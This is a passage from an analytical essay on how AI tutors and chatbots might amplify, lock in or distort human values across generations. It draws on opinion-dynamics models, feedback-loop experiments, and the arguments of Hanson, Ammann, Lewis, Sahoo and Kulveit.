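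Providers with opposing values could also prevent any one value from taking over. In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) put zealots, who never change their opinion, on both sides and found that the population never reaches a lasting consensus. In the long run, opinions in the population split, on average, in the same proportion as the zealots. With 120 zealots for one opinion and 60 for the other among 1,000 voters, about two-thirds of the population holds the first opinion. By the same logic, ten equally popular AIs, nine of which always favored independence, would pull a population toward 90 percent support for independence, just as a single AI that favored it in 90 percent of its answers would. With ten AIs, however, a family that valued obedience could choose the tenth.

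Providers' values may not differ much in practice. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models from five families to improve or draft social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, largely in the same directions, for example in favor of feminism and against atheism. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), all eight models except Grok scored between 19 and 39. If five equally popular providers' leans had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the five would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent providers.

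Providers differ in how often their models take a side. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT declined to take a position in 7 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemma declined in all 900. A teenager who gets no position from a chatbot may ask a parent or friend instead, so a provider whose model often declines has a smaller *m*, even if the opinions it does give match its competitors'.

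Competition might also restore some of the selection that a single teacher weakens. Seki and Ihara calculated their figures on the assumption that a variant doesn't affect its holder's chance of becoming the teacher. If families could compare AI tutors and drop those whose advice worked badly, variants that people were glad to have learned would be more likely to spread. But although a mother can tell within a term whether a tutor has improved her son's algebra, she may need twenty years to find out how it affected his priorities, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times.

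## Feedback between users and models, and the risk of lock-in

Developers train models on what people write and how they rate the models' answers. People then learn from the models, and their later writing and ratings help train the next version. *Technohybridism* lists experiments on how AI changes people's writing. In one, a model that follows instructions made different people's essays more alike. In another, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. Most of these experiments covered a single session, but if such text enters the training data, the next model will have less variety to learn from.

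This feedback loop could keep a population's values from changing, or shift them much further than an AI with fixed values would. Either could lead to lock-in, where one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

### When the loop holds values still and when it moves them

In the earlier example, children got a fifth of their values from an AI and the rest from adults, 60 percent of whom put independence first. Each generation closed a fifth of the gap between the population and the AI, so the outcome depends on how retraining changes that gap.

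| How often the AI favors independence | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As often as people currently do | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Always 70% of the time | 62% | 67% | 69% | 70% |
| 10 points more often than people currently do | 62% | 70% | 80% | 97% |
| Twice as far from an even split as people currently are | 62% | 75% | 92% | 99% |

The fixed AI's pull weakens as people catch up with it. An AI that learns from people but always adds ten points stays ahead of them, so its pull lasts until nearly everyone agrees. An AI that exaggerates the majority view shifts values fastest, and in a town where 40 percent of people initially valued independence, it would push that share toward zero. After one generation, however, the three cases look identical.

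The bias can be slight, as it was among the people who passed on miniature languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals (2026)* describes a simulation in which a small bias in how simple neural networks learned was enough to give random word meanings a shared logical structure over 300 generations.

An AI that mirrors people exactly doesn't change the average view, but it can still reduce variety. If it gives everyone the average answer and nothing else adds variety, differences between people shrink by a fifth each generation. After ten generations, about 11 percent of the original spread remains, so there are few unusual views from which a change could start.

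These numbers are invented. Ten generations is about 250 years, and retraining models every few months would not speed up the process much, because the pace depends mainly on how quickly people change.

### Small biases that grow

The best evidence that models exaggerate what they learn from people, and pass the exaggeration back, comes from a task with no moral content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

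A new group then did the task, giving their own answer in each trial before seeing the model's. Their initial answers were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before the exchange began, 56.3 percent on average during it, and 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. When people took the model's place in the chain, the bias did not grow significantly. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI and 11 percent of disagreements with a person. Part of this difference came from the AI label, since people also became more biased when they saw human answers they believed came from an AI.

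The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were hard to predict. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt toward "more sad," it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time, because the more common answer is the best guess when nothing else predicts the answer. Judgments about values are often unpredictable too, so a model that learns from people's ratings may exaggerate a slight majority.

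The experiment covered only one turn of the loop, since nobody trained a second model on the changed judgments, and it did not test whether the bias lasted. In a separate task, an accurate AI made people more accurate, so the loop does not create bias where there was none. The same paper also reports a test slightly closer to social attitudes, using images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men. After seeing them, participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent.

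Later work supports the basic finding. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports amplification in several groups of adults, but only for stereotypes about images of White men and women. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions (2026)* describes hiring experiments in which people matched a moderately biased AI's racial preferences almost exactly. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a study in which people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task kept making its mistakes when they worked alone.

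Warning people that the AI could be wrong reduced this effect. Warnings did not protect people from opinionated writing assistants, perhaps because people can look for a mistake when an AI misreads an image, but an opinion often contains no mistake to find.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can also make people too confident to change their minds. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with *N* agents who all estimate an unknown number. For example, one agent could be an AI, the others could be its users, and the number could be how much a strict curfew reduces accidents among teenagers.

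In every round, each agent makes a noisy measurement, which adds a fixed amount to its confidence. It also takes in what other agents report. A table of numbers called the trust matrix, **W**, sets how much each agent counts every other agent's stated confidence. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other agent, 0.5 means counting half of its confidence, and 1 means counting all of it. The AI gives each user a weight of *λ*₁, which represents how strongly it learns from user preferences. Each user gives the AI a weight of *λ*₂. Users don't talk to one another, so all the other entries are 0. Total confidence, *c*, then follows

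*c*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ₊₁ + **W***c*ₜ,

where *e* is the confidence that comes from an agent's own measurements. Estimates combine in the same way, with more confident ones counting for more.

A mother who tells an AI what she thinks about curfews is partly repeating what it told her last time. The AI treats her report as new evidence, and she then takes its next answer as an independent opinion, even though it is partly based on her own report.

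With 100 users, suppose each reports one unit of confidence and both weights are 0.1. The AI counts a tenth of each report, which gives it 10 units. Each user counts a tenth of that, which adds one unit. The users have got back all the confidence they sent, without anyone learning anything new. In general, each round trip multiplies confidence by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂, and the critical threshold is

(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ = 1.

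With 100 users and one model, any mutual trust above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. Below that threshold, measurements eventually outweigh borrowed confidence, and everyone approaches the truth. Above it, borrowed confidence keeps growing. With trust weights of 0.11, it grows by 21 percent per round trip, while measurements add only a fixed amount each round. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the shared estimate stays close to where the earliest measurements put it.

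The theorem as printed, that each agent's private estimate misses the truth, can't be right, because a private estimate is an average of that agent's own measurements and improves with each one. The proof is about the combined estimate, for which the argument makes sense.

"False" also overstates the result, since the proof shows only that the combined estimate is not exactly right. With 100 users, early errors largely cancel out. With weights of 0.11, a rough calculation from the same equations puts the final error at about 3 percent of the typical error in a single measurement. The more serious problem is that people stop learning, so a locked-in population would hardly notice if cars became safer and curfews mattered less.

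A chatbot with a billion users would not necessarily cause lock-in, although the formula also seems to imply that it would. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI's weights on all its users add up to a fixed total, Λ, the condition becomes Λ*λ*₂ > 1, and the number of users no longer matters. If *λ*₂ is 0.1, lock-in would require the AI to give all its users together more weight than it would give ten fully trusted people, which is not guaranteed but not very demanding.

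Nobody seems to have measured these weights in real life. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs (2025)*, people switched to the AI's opposing view in 21 percent of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22 percent. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation (2025)* reports that people's agreement with an AI rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent over four weeks. Neither figure is an estimate of *λ*₂, but both suggest that it isn't negligible and may grow.

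### If values have no true answer

The biggest objection to applying this model to values is that it needs something to measure. Experience provides evidence about whether a curfew reduces accidents, and by how much. But there may be no correct answer to how much obedience matters compared with independence. In that case people have nothing to measure, and it makes no sense to say they will lock in a false belief. Someone who thinks there are moral truths, and that people can each get some independent evidence of them, could still apply the theorem directly.

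The same double counting applies to values, even if there is no moral truth. A girl who believes in respecting her parents may hear a chatbot agree and treat that as a second opinion, although the chatbot learned partly from people like her. She then becomes more confident in that value than the exchange justifies. Many values also rest on factual beliefs. A father who values obedience because he thinks strict rules keep children safe will be slower to reconsider that value if his belief about safety has become fixed.

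The threshold does not carry over so well. It marks the point at which borrowed confidence outgrows a steady supply of new evidence, and without that supply even slight trust in a shared AI can bring everyone together eventually. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied a model of this kind. People start with one belief each and receive no further evidence. In each round they average the beliefs of the people they listen to with the AI's output, *a*, which changes according to

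*a*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ* *a*ₜ + (1 − *ρ*)*b*ₜ.

Here *b* is the average belief in the population, weighted by how much each group contributes to the training data. A high *ρ* means the AI updates slowly. Everyone ends up with the same belief, a weighted average of their starting beliefs. The AI changes whose starting belief counts for more, even on questions that have no true answer.

Suppose two-thirds of a population rate independence at 5 on a six-point scale and the rest rate it at 2, for an average of 4. People are four times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone outside it. Without AI, they settle at 4.25, because the majority hears little from the minority. If people give an AI a weight of 20 percent, the AI keeps half of its old output in each round, and the majority supplies 90 percent of the weight in the AI's training data, they settle at 4.44.

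Acemoglu and colleagues compared such outcomes with an average that counts everyone equally. They found that if the AI updates too quickly, almost no choice of training weights reliably brings people closer to that average across different patterns of segregation and AI use. Quick updates feed the AI's own influence back into its training before other views can balance it. For values, the equal average is a reasonable benchmark for whether AI has given some groups more say than others, though it is not the truth.

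Real populations rarely reach complete agreement. *Redundancy Is Not Independence (2026)* reviews older models of opinion, including one in which people never fully give up their first view. Most adults have settled dispositions and seem closer to the people in that model, so a feedback loop between users and AI would probably change a population's values mainly through the young.

### One hundred simulated people

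To see how the loop might work in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The same model played an expert authority whose views came from the group. In each round, the simulated people stated their beliefs, consulted the authority and updated their views according to how much they had been told to trust it.

The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Two were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected and whether population decline is good for future generations. The other two were whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. On every topic, the agents converged near one end of a scale from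 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended close to 0.9.

The instructions probably produced some of this convergence. The researchers told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, and they made the authority choose one of the existing beliefs instead of a compromise. They also report no comparison in which the authority ignored the group, so the simulation can't show how much of the convergence came from feedback.

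The choice of model also affects whether a group's opinions converge. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations (2026)* started agents with an even split between strong agreement and strong disagreement. In most setups, agents using Meta's Llama moved toward agreement, while those using Google's Gemma stayed evenly split for 100 rounds. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real? (2026)* likewise found that groups of models that yield to others converge, while groups of more resistant models do not.

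In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics (2026)*, agents disagreed less after hearing from everyone, whichever model they were based on, but the size of the drop varied greatly between models. The agents based on GPT-4.1, a larger relative of the model Qiu and colleagues used, behaved most like people who stay partly attached to their first opinion. Simulations like these help researchers work out how lock-in could happen, but they are weak evidence that people would behave the same way.

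### What real conversations show

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a free website in 2023 and 2024. They used a model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They then selected the 2.5 percent most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

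The main measure of variety is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from people's messages. It equals 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are always identical. A score of 0.5 means roughly that all the concepts in the messages fit on a branch holding about 2,300 of the 5.4 million concepts.

If people and models reinforce each other's ideas, the variety of those ideas should start falling faster after the release of a new model version trained on data from more recent users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three testable updates, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. Over the whole period, however, the variety of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

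The researchers then followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for differences such as language and conversation length. All six of their estimates linked updates to less variety, but only two were significant. The estimate on the main measure, based on 181 users, was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

A new version of a model can differ from the last in many ways besides what it learned from users. If it refused more political questions, for example, people might stop asking them, and variety would fall without any feedback loop. The analysis also measures only what people bring up, and a woman who stops asking a chatbot about religion may be as devout as before. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and preliminary.

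Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed critique since, and the models in the data are now several generations old. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list gradual convergence of views and drift in users' values among the long-term effects researchers should track. They explain that this is hard because chat logs alone can't establish causes and companies hold most of the long-term records.

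### What could prevent lock-in

Competition helps most if rival models learn from different people. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, 100 users who share one AI become locked in when mutual trust between the users and the AI exceeds 0.1. If ten AIs each learn from a different ten of those users, trust has to exceed 0.32. Acemoglu and colleagues found that local systems, each learning from the group that knows a topic best, always improved learning compared with having no AI, and that replacing them with one global system made learning worse on at least one topic. But companies that train on the same internet text, including their rivals' output, are closer to sharing one feedback loop.

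Users' doubts can keep one product from taking over a market. In *Competing Technologies*, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010) simulated markets in which each sale makes a product more attractive to the next buyer, so that one product normally takes over. When they made buyers more uncertain or more reflective, competing products tended to survive. Families who regularly question their chatbot's advice might similarly keep rival chatbots in use.

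Personalization replaces one large feedback loop with many small ones. Qiu and colleagues warn that this only shrinks the echo chamber, but their formula is more encouraging. With a single user, the condition for lock-in becomes *λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1, so the user and the chatbot would each have to trust the other about as much as themselves. A chatbot that readily agrees with its user could come close to this, and Dohnány et al. describe how chatbots' tendencies and users' own biases can reinforce beliefs in vulnerable people. Akbulut and colleagues found that people disclosed more about themselves over the same sessions in which they came to feel closer to a chatbot. Those disclosures would give the chatbot more to agree with. Personal loops could therefore lock many individuals into their views while the population stays varied.

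Learning from sources outside the loop can stop a runaway drift even if it supplies only a small part of what children learn. Return to the AI that always favors independence ten points more often than people do. If a share *r* of children's values comes from a source that stays at 60 percent, the population settles at

0.6 + (0.2 × 0.1)/*r*.

That is 80 percent if *r* is 0.1 and 70 percent if *r* is 0.2, instead of nearly everyone. A scripture or a community that doesn't use AI could be such a source.

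Contact with people who don't use AI limits AI's influence less than it seems to, because those people may pick up that influence secondhand. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) argues that habits people form with chatbots spread through their conversations with others.

People who refuse to change their minds, called zealots in the voter model, can also prevent full agreement. Developers could support dissent by giving minority views extra weight in training, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that this helped only when groups were moderately separate. It overcorrected when groups mixed freely, and when they hardly mixed, the majority's views could not balance the extra weight.

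A developer could break the loop by training a model on fixed principles and ignoring how users' values change. The model's leanings would then stop reinforcing themselves, but users would be learning from an AI whose values stay fixed, and they would lose whatever influence they had over those values.

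## When a change in values counts as a distortion

Suppose surveys show that young people care less about obedience than their grandparents did, and that chatbots caused part of the change. To call this a distortion, we need a standard for what makes a change in values objectionable. People who worry about AI and culture rely on at least four, often without saying which. A change is bad by a survival standard if it makes the culture less able to last, by a process standard if it bypasses people's judgment, by an endorsement standard if those affected would reject it on reflection, and by a fair-influence standard if a few people decide for everyone.

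The same case can count as a distortion by one standard and not by another. The table compares four cases. In the first, nearly every child uses a chatbot that slightly favors independence, though nobody planned this. In the second, a state tutor quietly teaches pupils to obey officials. In the third, each generation thinks about obedience and gives it a little less weight than the one before, until children feel they owe their parents nothing. In the fourth, a religious community uses AI to pass on its values unchanged.

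| Case | Survival | Process | Endorsement | Fair influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with an unplanned lean | Bad only if the culture shrinks as a result | Doubtful, since few users notice | Depends on whom we ask | Bad if one company gives most of the answers |
| State tutor | Acceptable if the state lasts | Bad | Parents may object when pupils don't | Bad |
| Many small steps | Bad only if the end point can't last | Acceptable | Each generation accepts its own step, but the first would reject the result | Acceptable |
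| Sealed community | Good | Bad for the children | Members approve, but may know nothing else | Parents decide for all their descendants |

### Hanson's argument about survival

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case for judging values by whether they help a culture last. The argument in *Our Big Oops* has four premises.

1. Some features of a culture improve mainly through competition between whole cultures. One family can try a new tool, but it can't by itself change what earns respect or when people marry.
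2. There are far fewer cultures than there were. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture that the world's elites share.
3. Selection between cultures is weaker. Three hundred years ago, war, famine and disease often finished off a culture with harmful habits. Cultures now rarely die, and the main pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.
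4. Cultures and their surroundings change faster. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who campaign for changes that mostly have nothing to do with helping a culture last.

Hanson concludes that shared norms are drifting in ways that harm the cultures that hold them. His main example is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), would then dominate the world within a few centuries. Once these groups became rich and peaceful, their norms would start to drift too.

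*Abstraction Worsens Drift* argues that values in particular might be miscopied, because people have to infer an abstract value from what others do, which is harder to do reliably than copying a specific rule. Hanson doubts that these errors cancel out when everyone learns from the same few films, songs and historical events. A shared AI tutor would be another such source.

The third premise may exaggerate how well selection worked in the past. *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) points out that clear cases of one culture displacing another, such as industrial societies overtaking preindustrial ones, involved enormous advantages. Small advantages take much longer to have an effect. If two cultures start out the same size and one grows 1 percent more per generation, it takes about 220 generations, or 5,500 years, to reach nine-tenths of their combined population. With a 10 percent advantage, it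 takes nearly 600 years. Selection in peasant societies may therefore have removed disastrous values while leaving many mildly harmful ones in place.

### What "maladaptive" means for a value

Several of Hanson's readers have complained that he never clearly defines "maladaptive." One commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* distinguishes a culture's ability to spread itself from its ability to help its members have children. A culture can do the first well and the second badly. For example, a city and a region of villages might each have 100 adults. The city's adults have 70 children and the villagers have 140. If 30 of the villagers' children grow up and adopt city values, the next generation has 100 city people and 110 villagers. The city's values reduce fertility, but they persist as long as other people's children keep adopting them.

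It is also unclear for whom this is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the Amish replace a liberal culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson fears losing things like innovation and liberal norms, which matter to people inside the present culture. He largely accepts this in a comment on the post, saying that people value things about their culture that would disappear if a very different one replaced it. That worry is sensible, but it makes survival a means of protecting what people already endorse, and a value isn't good just because it can last. A critic's blog post, *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America*, attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, a culture could be good at surviving because it treats women unfairly.

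Not all of this change is aimless drift. Some changes in norms are reasonable responses to new facts. Contraception weakens one practical argument for chastity, and parents who expect all their children to live have less reason to have many. Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, says that norm changes in general are "not mostly driven by reason," but he also allows that some move in a predictable direction, as wealth and peace let people slip back toward the habits of foragers, with more leisure and less religion. This objection doesn't refute his forecast, because a reasoned change can still lower the birth rate. But it does mean that a fall in fertility can't show that people changed their values thoughtlessly.

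The evidence for a general decline is thin. If the world's elites really share one culture, falling birth rates in fifty countries are closer to one observation than to fifty. Hanson also lists mental illness, drug addiction and overregulation as possible symptoms, but each has many other explanations. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay, accepts that modern culture is badly adapted but doubts the forecast of collapse. The economist Charles Jones, whose model links a shrinking population to stalled innovation, wrote that his results "are not a forecast." The essay also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who think innovation now depends less on population size because of universities and other specialized institutions. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

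The forecast about insular groups is just as sensitive to its assumptions. A group of 400,000 that doubles every twenty years reaches about 410 million in two centuries. If more of its children leave and it grows by only 50% every twenty years, it reaches 23 million. Large groups also tend to split, and some branches may become more liberal.

### Whether AI would continue the drift or end it

Hanson's answers to this mostly concern the cultures of AIs themselves, including simulated human brains, rather than chatbots that teach children. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he argues that people could copy such minds so quickly that the minds' wages would fall to subsistence. Poverty and conflict would then restore the harsh selection that peasant cultures faced. But if people kept tight control over AIs out of fear, the AIs could not form separate cultures, and the whole civilization would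 continue to drift. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* is more hopeful. It argues that people resist letting markets run their families and schools but seem more willing to let markets shape AIs, and that the resulting competition might be strong enough to end the drift. Hanson thinks this could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from competition, or fear AIs so much that they tie them to human culture.

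In two posts from 2026, he treats changing values as normal. *AI is Acceleration* argues that descendants have always changed their values against their ancestors' wishes, and that AI mainly makes such changes happen sooner. He still expects culture outside work to become adaptive again eventually, and thinks AIs working for subsistence wages could speed this up. In *this time is always different*, he describes AIs as descendants who inherit human values through human texts. He admits that the world suffers from too many big cultural changes, but opposes a pause on AI because societies that blocked big changes have usually done badly.

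These answers agree that AI could end the drift only if many AI cultures competed and the less successful ones died out. Today's chatbots don't meet this condition, because a few companies serve most users and a company can change a model's values for reasons unrelated to how its users' lives turn out. By Hanson's reasoning, a shared AI tutor would probably make the problem worse, because it would reduce variety among cultures without adding selection between them. It would also weaken selection within a culture, since everyone would have the same teacher.

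A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* raised a deeper difficulty with the hopeful version, asking why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. A civilization of AIs that cared about neither obedience nor independence might last for a million years. Anyone who would regret that outcome needs to judge changes in values by a standard other than survival.

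### Whether people could steer the change

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, judges a change in values by how it comes about. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government gets and uses power rather than whether its decisions are good. Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel senses that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley gets hooked after a recommendation algorithm plays one jazz video after another.

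All three end up with the same taste, so the taste itself can't explain why Elsa's case is disturbing. Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a change depends on how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. Daniel could have walked out of any concert, but Elsa soon lost that freedom. Finley's case is mixed because nobody forced the videos on him, but the algorithm served the company's interests and may have exploited his habits.

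A chatbot with an unintended bias is most like Finley's algorithm. It doesn't force anything on anyone, but people can't easily control an influence they don't notice, and most users of opinionated writing assistants didn't notice the influence on them. The state tutor is closer to the cult, though much milder. By this standard, the eight-week covert campaign about basic income was objectionable because it tried to bypass people's judgment, even though it barely changed their opinions.

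Applied strictly, the standard would count every upbringing as a distortion, because toddlers don't direct how they learn to share, and parents teach obedience long before a child can assess it. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and says it needs testing on parenting and education. One reasonable adjustment is to ask whether an upbringing leaves a child able to question it later. A mother who insists that her daughter obey at age four but listens to her objections at fourteen would pass that test. An AI tutor would fail it if it changed the subject whenever the girl asked why she should obey.

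Reversibility can't be essential either. Having a child irreversibly changes what people care about, yet few would call the change illegitimate in people who chose parenthood freely. Ammann also accepts that her standard rules out some good results. It forbids pressing a button that would instantly make everyone oppose war, unless people could back out. She thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse results.

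Her account also covers the opposite wrong, preventing people from changing their values when they have good reason to. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value collapse," in which people reduce a rich value to a simple measure, focus on what it captures, and stop noticing what it leaves out. Suppose a school wants pupils to be respectful and has its AI tutor score how rarely they interrupt. A teacher doing the scoring might notice that a boy who interrupts to defend a classmate is showing respect, and revise the rule. The tutor would apply the rule more consistently, so the school might never find out that its idea of respect was too narrow.

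### Small steps that end somewhere unwelcome

Asking people whether they would approve of a change on reflection seems more democratic, but the answer depends on when we ask. Someone who values obedience may dread becoming a person who doesn't, yet be content after it happens. Philosophers who write about life-changing experiences face the same puzzle, since a person judges the change by different values before and after it.

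The puzzle gets worse over many generations. Suppose people rate the importance of obedience on a six-point scale. Each generation accepts a difference of up to 0.2 points from its parents, but nobody would accept a society more than 1 point away from their own view. If the average falls by 0.2 points each generation, every generation approves of its own step. But after six generations the average is 1.2 points below where it began, and the first generation would reject the result. After fifteen, it has fallen by 3 points.

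If each generation judges only its own change in values, the whole series of changes is approved, however far it moves from the original values. Giving the first generation a veto would prevent this, but it would also block changes now widely seen as progress. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* observes that most people from 1500 would be horrified by women voting and owning land. Giving the last generation the final word is no better, because thoroughly indoctrinated people also approve of the values they have.

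A better question is whether the first generation could follow the path and accept the reasons for each step. Two towns could end up with the same low regard for obedience in different ways. In one, parents learned over time that strict rules did little to keep children safe and made them less honest. In the other, a writing assistant softened every family rule a little and people got used to the result. An ancestor might dislike the change in the first town but still see why people changed their minds. In the second, the only explanation would be that the wording had shifted. The endorsement standard therefore has to be combined with the process standard to distinguish these two outcomes, which look the same in a survey.

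A problem remains even after we separate ends from means, because few people know which of their values are the deep ones. Some people deny that there is still a problem, since they think a person's deepest values should never change and everything else should change as circumstances require. On this view, the father who values obedience only because it keeps his children safe should drop it if it stops keeping them safe. But a grandmother may never have asked herself whether obedience is good in itself or good for something, and her grandchildren can't tell from her example which she meant to pass on.

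### Power over the next generation

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, including people not yet born. He reasoned that every generation shapes its successors and resists its predecessors, so a generation that learned to mold its descendants completely would leave them weaker than itself, however good their machines were. A small group within that generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the choices.

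Lewis knew that teachers had always tried to shape the young, but he expected the Conditioners to differ from them in two ways. First, they would be more effective. Earlier schemes had mostly failed, which he credited to the "beneficent obstinacy" of mothers, nurses and children. Second, earlier teachers had themselves lived by the values they taught, which came from a moral tradition that he called the Tao and believed civilizations broadly shared. The Conditioners would stand outside every tradition and treat values as products to design. With no values left to guide the choice, he thought, they would follow whatever impulses they happened to have.

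His first condition is still some way from being met. Even China's new politics textbooks left most students unpersuaded, so people can still resist attempts to shape their values. AI developers only partly meet the second condition. Training a model on human writing passes on values that people inherited, but developers then choose which of those values to strengthen.

If children get a fifth of their values from AI, as in the earlier illustration, and the rest in equal shares from a country's 10 million adults, a company that supplied the only AI would have as much influence as 2.5 million of those adults. That is unfair by this standard even if the company's values are excellent and nobody complains. Teachers and broadcasters have always had more than an equal share too, so the objection is strongest where one supplier reaches nearly everyone and the public can't remove it or argue back.

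Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, extends the worry from companies to AI systems. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" to mean a process in which AI gradually displaces people from creating, selecting, passing on and arguing about culture. Eventually culture no longer mainly serves people, and they can't tell that this has happened. AI can displace people by making stories and songs, by choosing which of them spread, and by replacing the friends and mentors with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last the most serious.

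Sahoo thinks this is hard to resist because people judge culture by values they got from it. A worker notices losing a job, but someone whose values have shifted just wants different things. Elections and public consultations may therefore come too late. Sahoo proposes that citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, set binding rules for each new kind of cultural AI before its release.

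The point about hidden change is a good one, but it makes the claim hard to test. If people complain, they have noticed a loss, and if they don't, a defender of the theory can count their silence as a symptom. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a volatile persona called Sydney, which spread through news stories that could become training data for later models. Sahoo calls this memetic capture on a small scale, but it doesn't fit the definition well because journalists noticed Sydney almost immediately. Human control also doesn't guarantee fair influence. If a single ministry wrote all of a country's textbooks without AI, humans would fully control that part of culture, but nearly everyone would have no say in it.

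### Ideas that no longer need people

People have to stay alive to pass on ideas, which has always limited how harmful an idea can be. Kulveit gives an example in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856, Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Nobody seems to believe the prophecy today, because the belief ruined the community that held it.

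Kulveit compares this to disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly it can become. That limit doesn't protect a species the virus infects only occasionally, because the virus spreads mainly in another species. Ideas that spread mainly between AIs would likewise not depend on people staying alive. Kulveit thinks ideas that lead people to destroy themselves outright are less likely than ideas that persuade people to devote large amounts of resources to spreading them. His other examples include a movement that urges people to hand the future to AIs, and a culture that slowly restricts people's freedom in the name of preventing harm.

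Commenters on the essay made two strong objections. The first was that most ideas have never needed the Xhosa to spread, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million, so there is no reason to expect an idea to harm a group it doesn't depend on. The second was that people already waste their resources in many ways, and being talked into a bad cause by an AI is one more case rather than a separate crisis.

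The first objection shows that removing a limit is different from pushing something past it. Serious harm also requires competition for something people need, such as money, energy or attention. Ideas in AI systems still depend heavily on people, because people pay for the computers and decide which models to keep. So the limit still exists, though it is probably weaker than it was. The essay also exposes a weakness in the survival standard, since an idea can flourish even if the people who first held it do not.

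### Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describes the opposite danger, in which AI helps some people keep their values exactly as they are. He imagines a future in which humans still control AI, power is widely spread and everyone has enough to live on. AI-made entertainment and persuasion have become so effective that parents are right to fear them. AI also makes it easy for parents to shut out the outside world. It can write ten thousand absorbing novels that fit a family's faith, teach calculus brilliantly without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If people also stop aging, the elders who made the rules remain in the community. A homeschool group might still be teaching a thousand years from now that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

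Small improvements in copying would make a large difference over that time. Suppose a community has just enough children to replace itself, gains no converts and loses everyone who abandons its values. Over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, it would shrink as follows.

| Children who keep the values in each generation | Community left after 40 generations |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 67% |
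| 99.9% | 96% |

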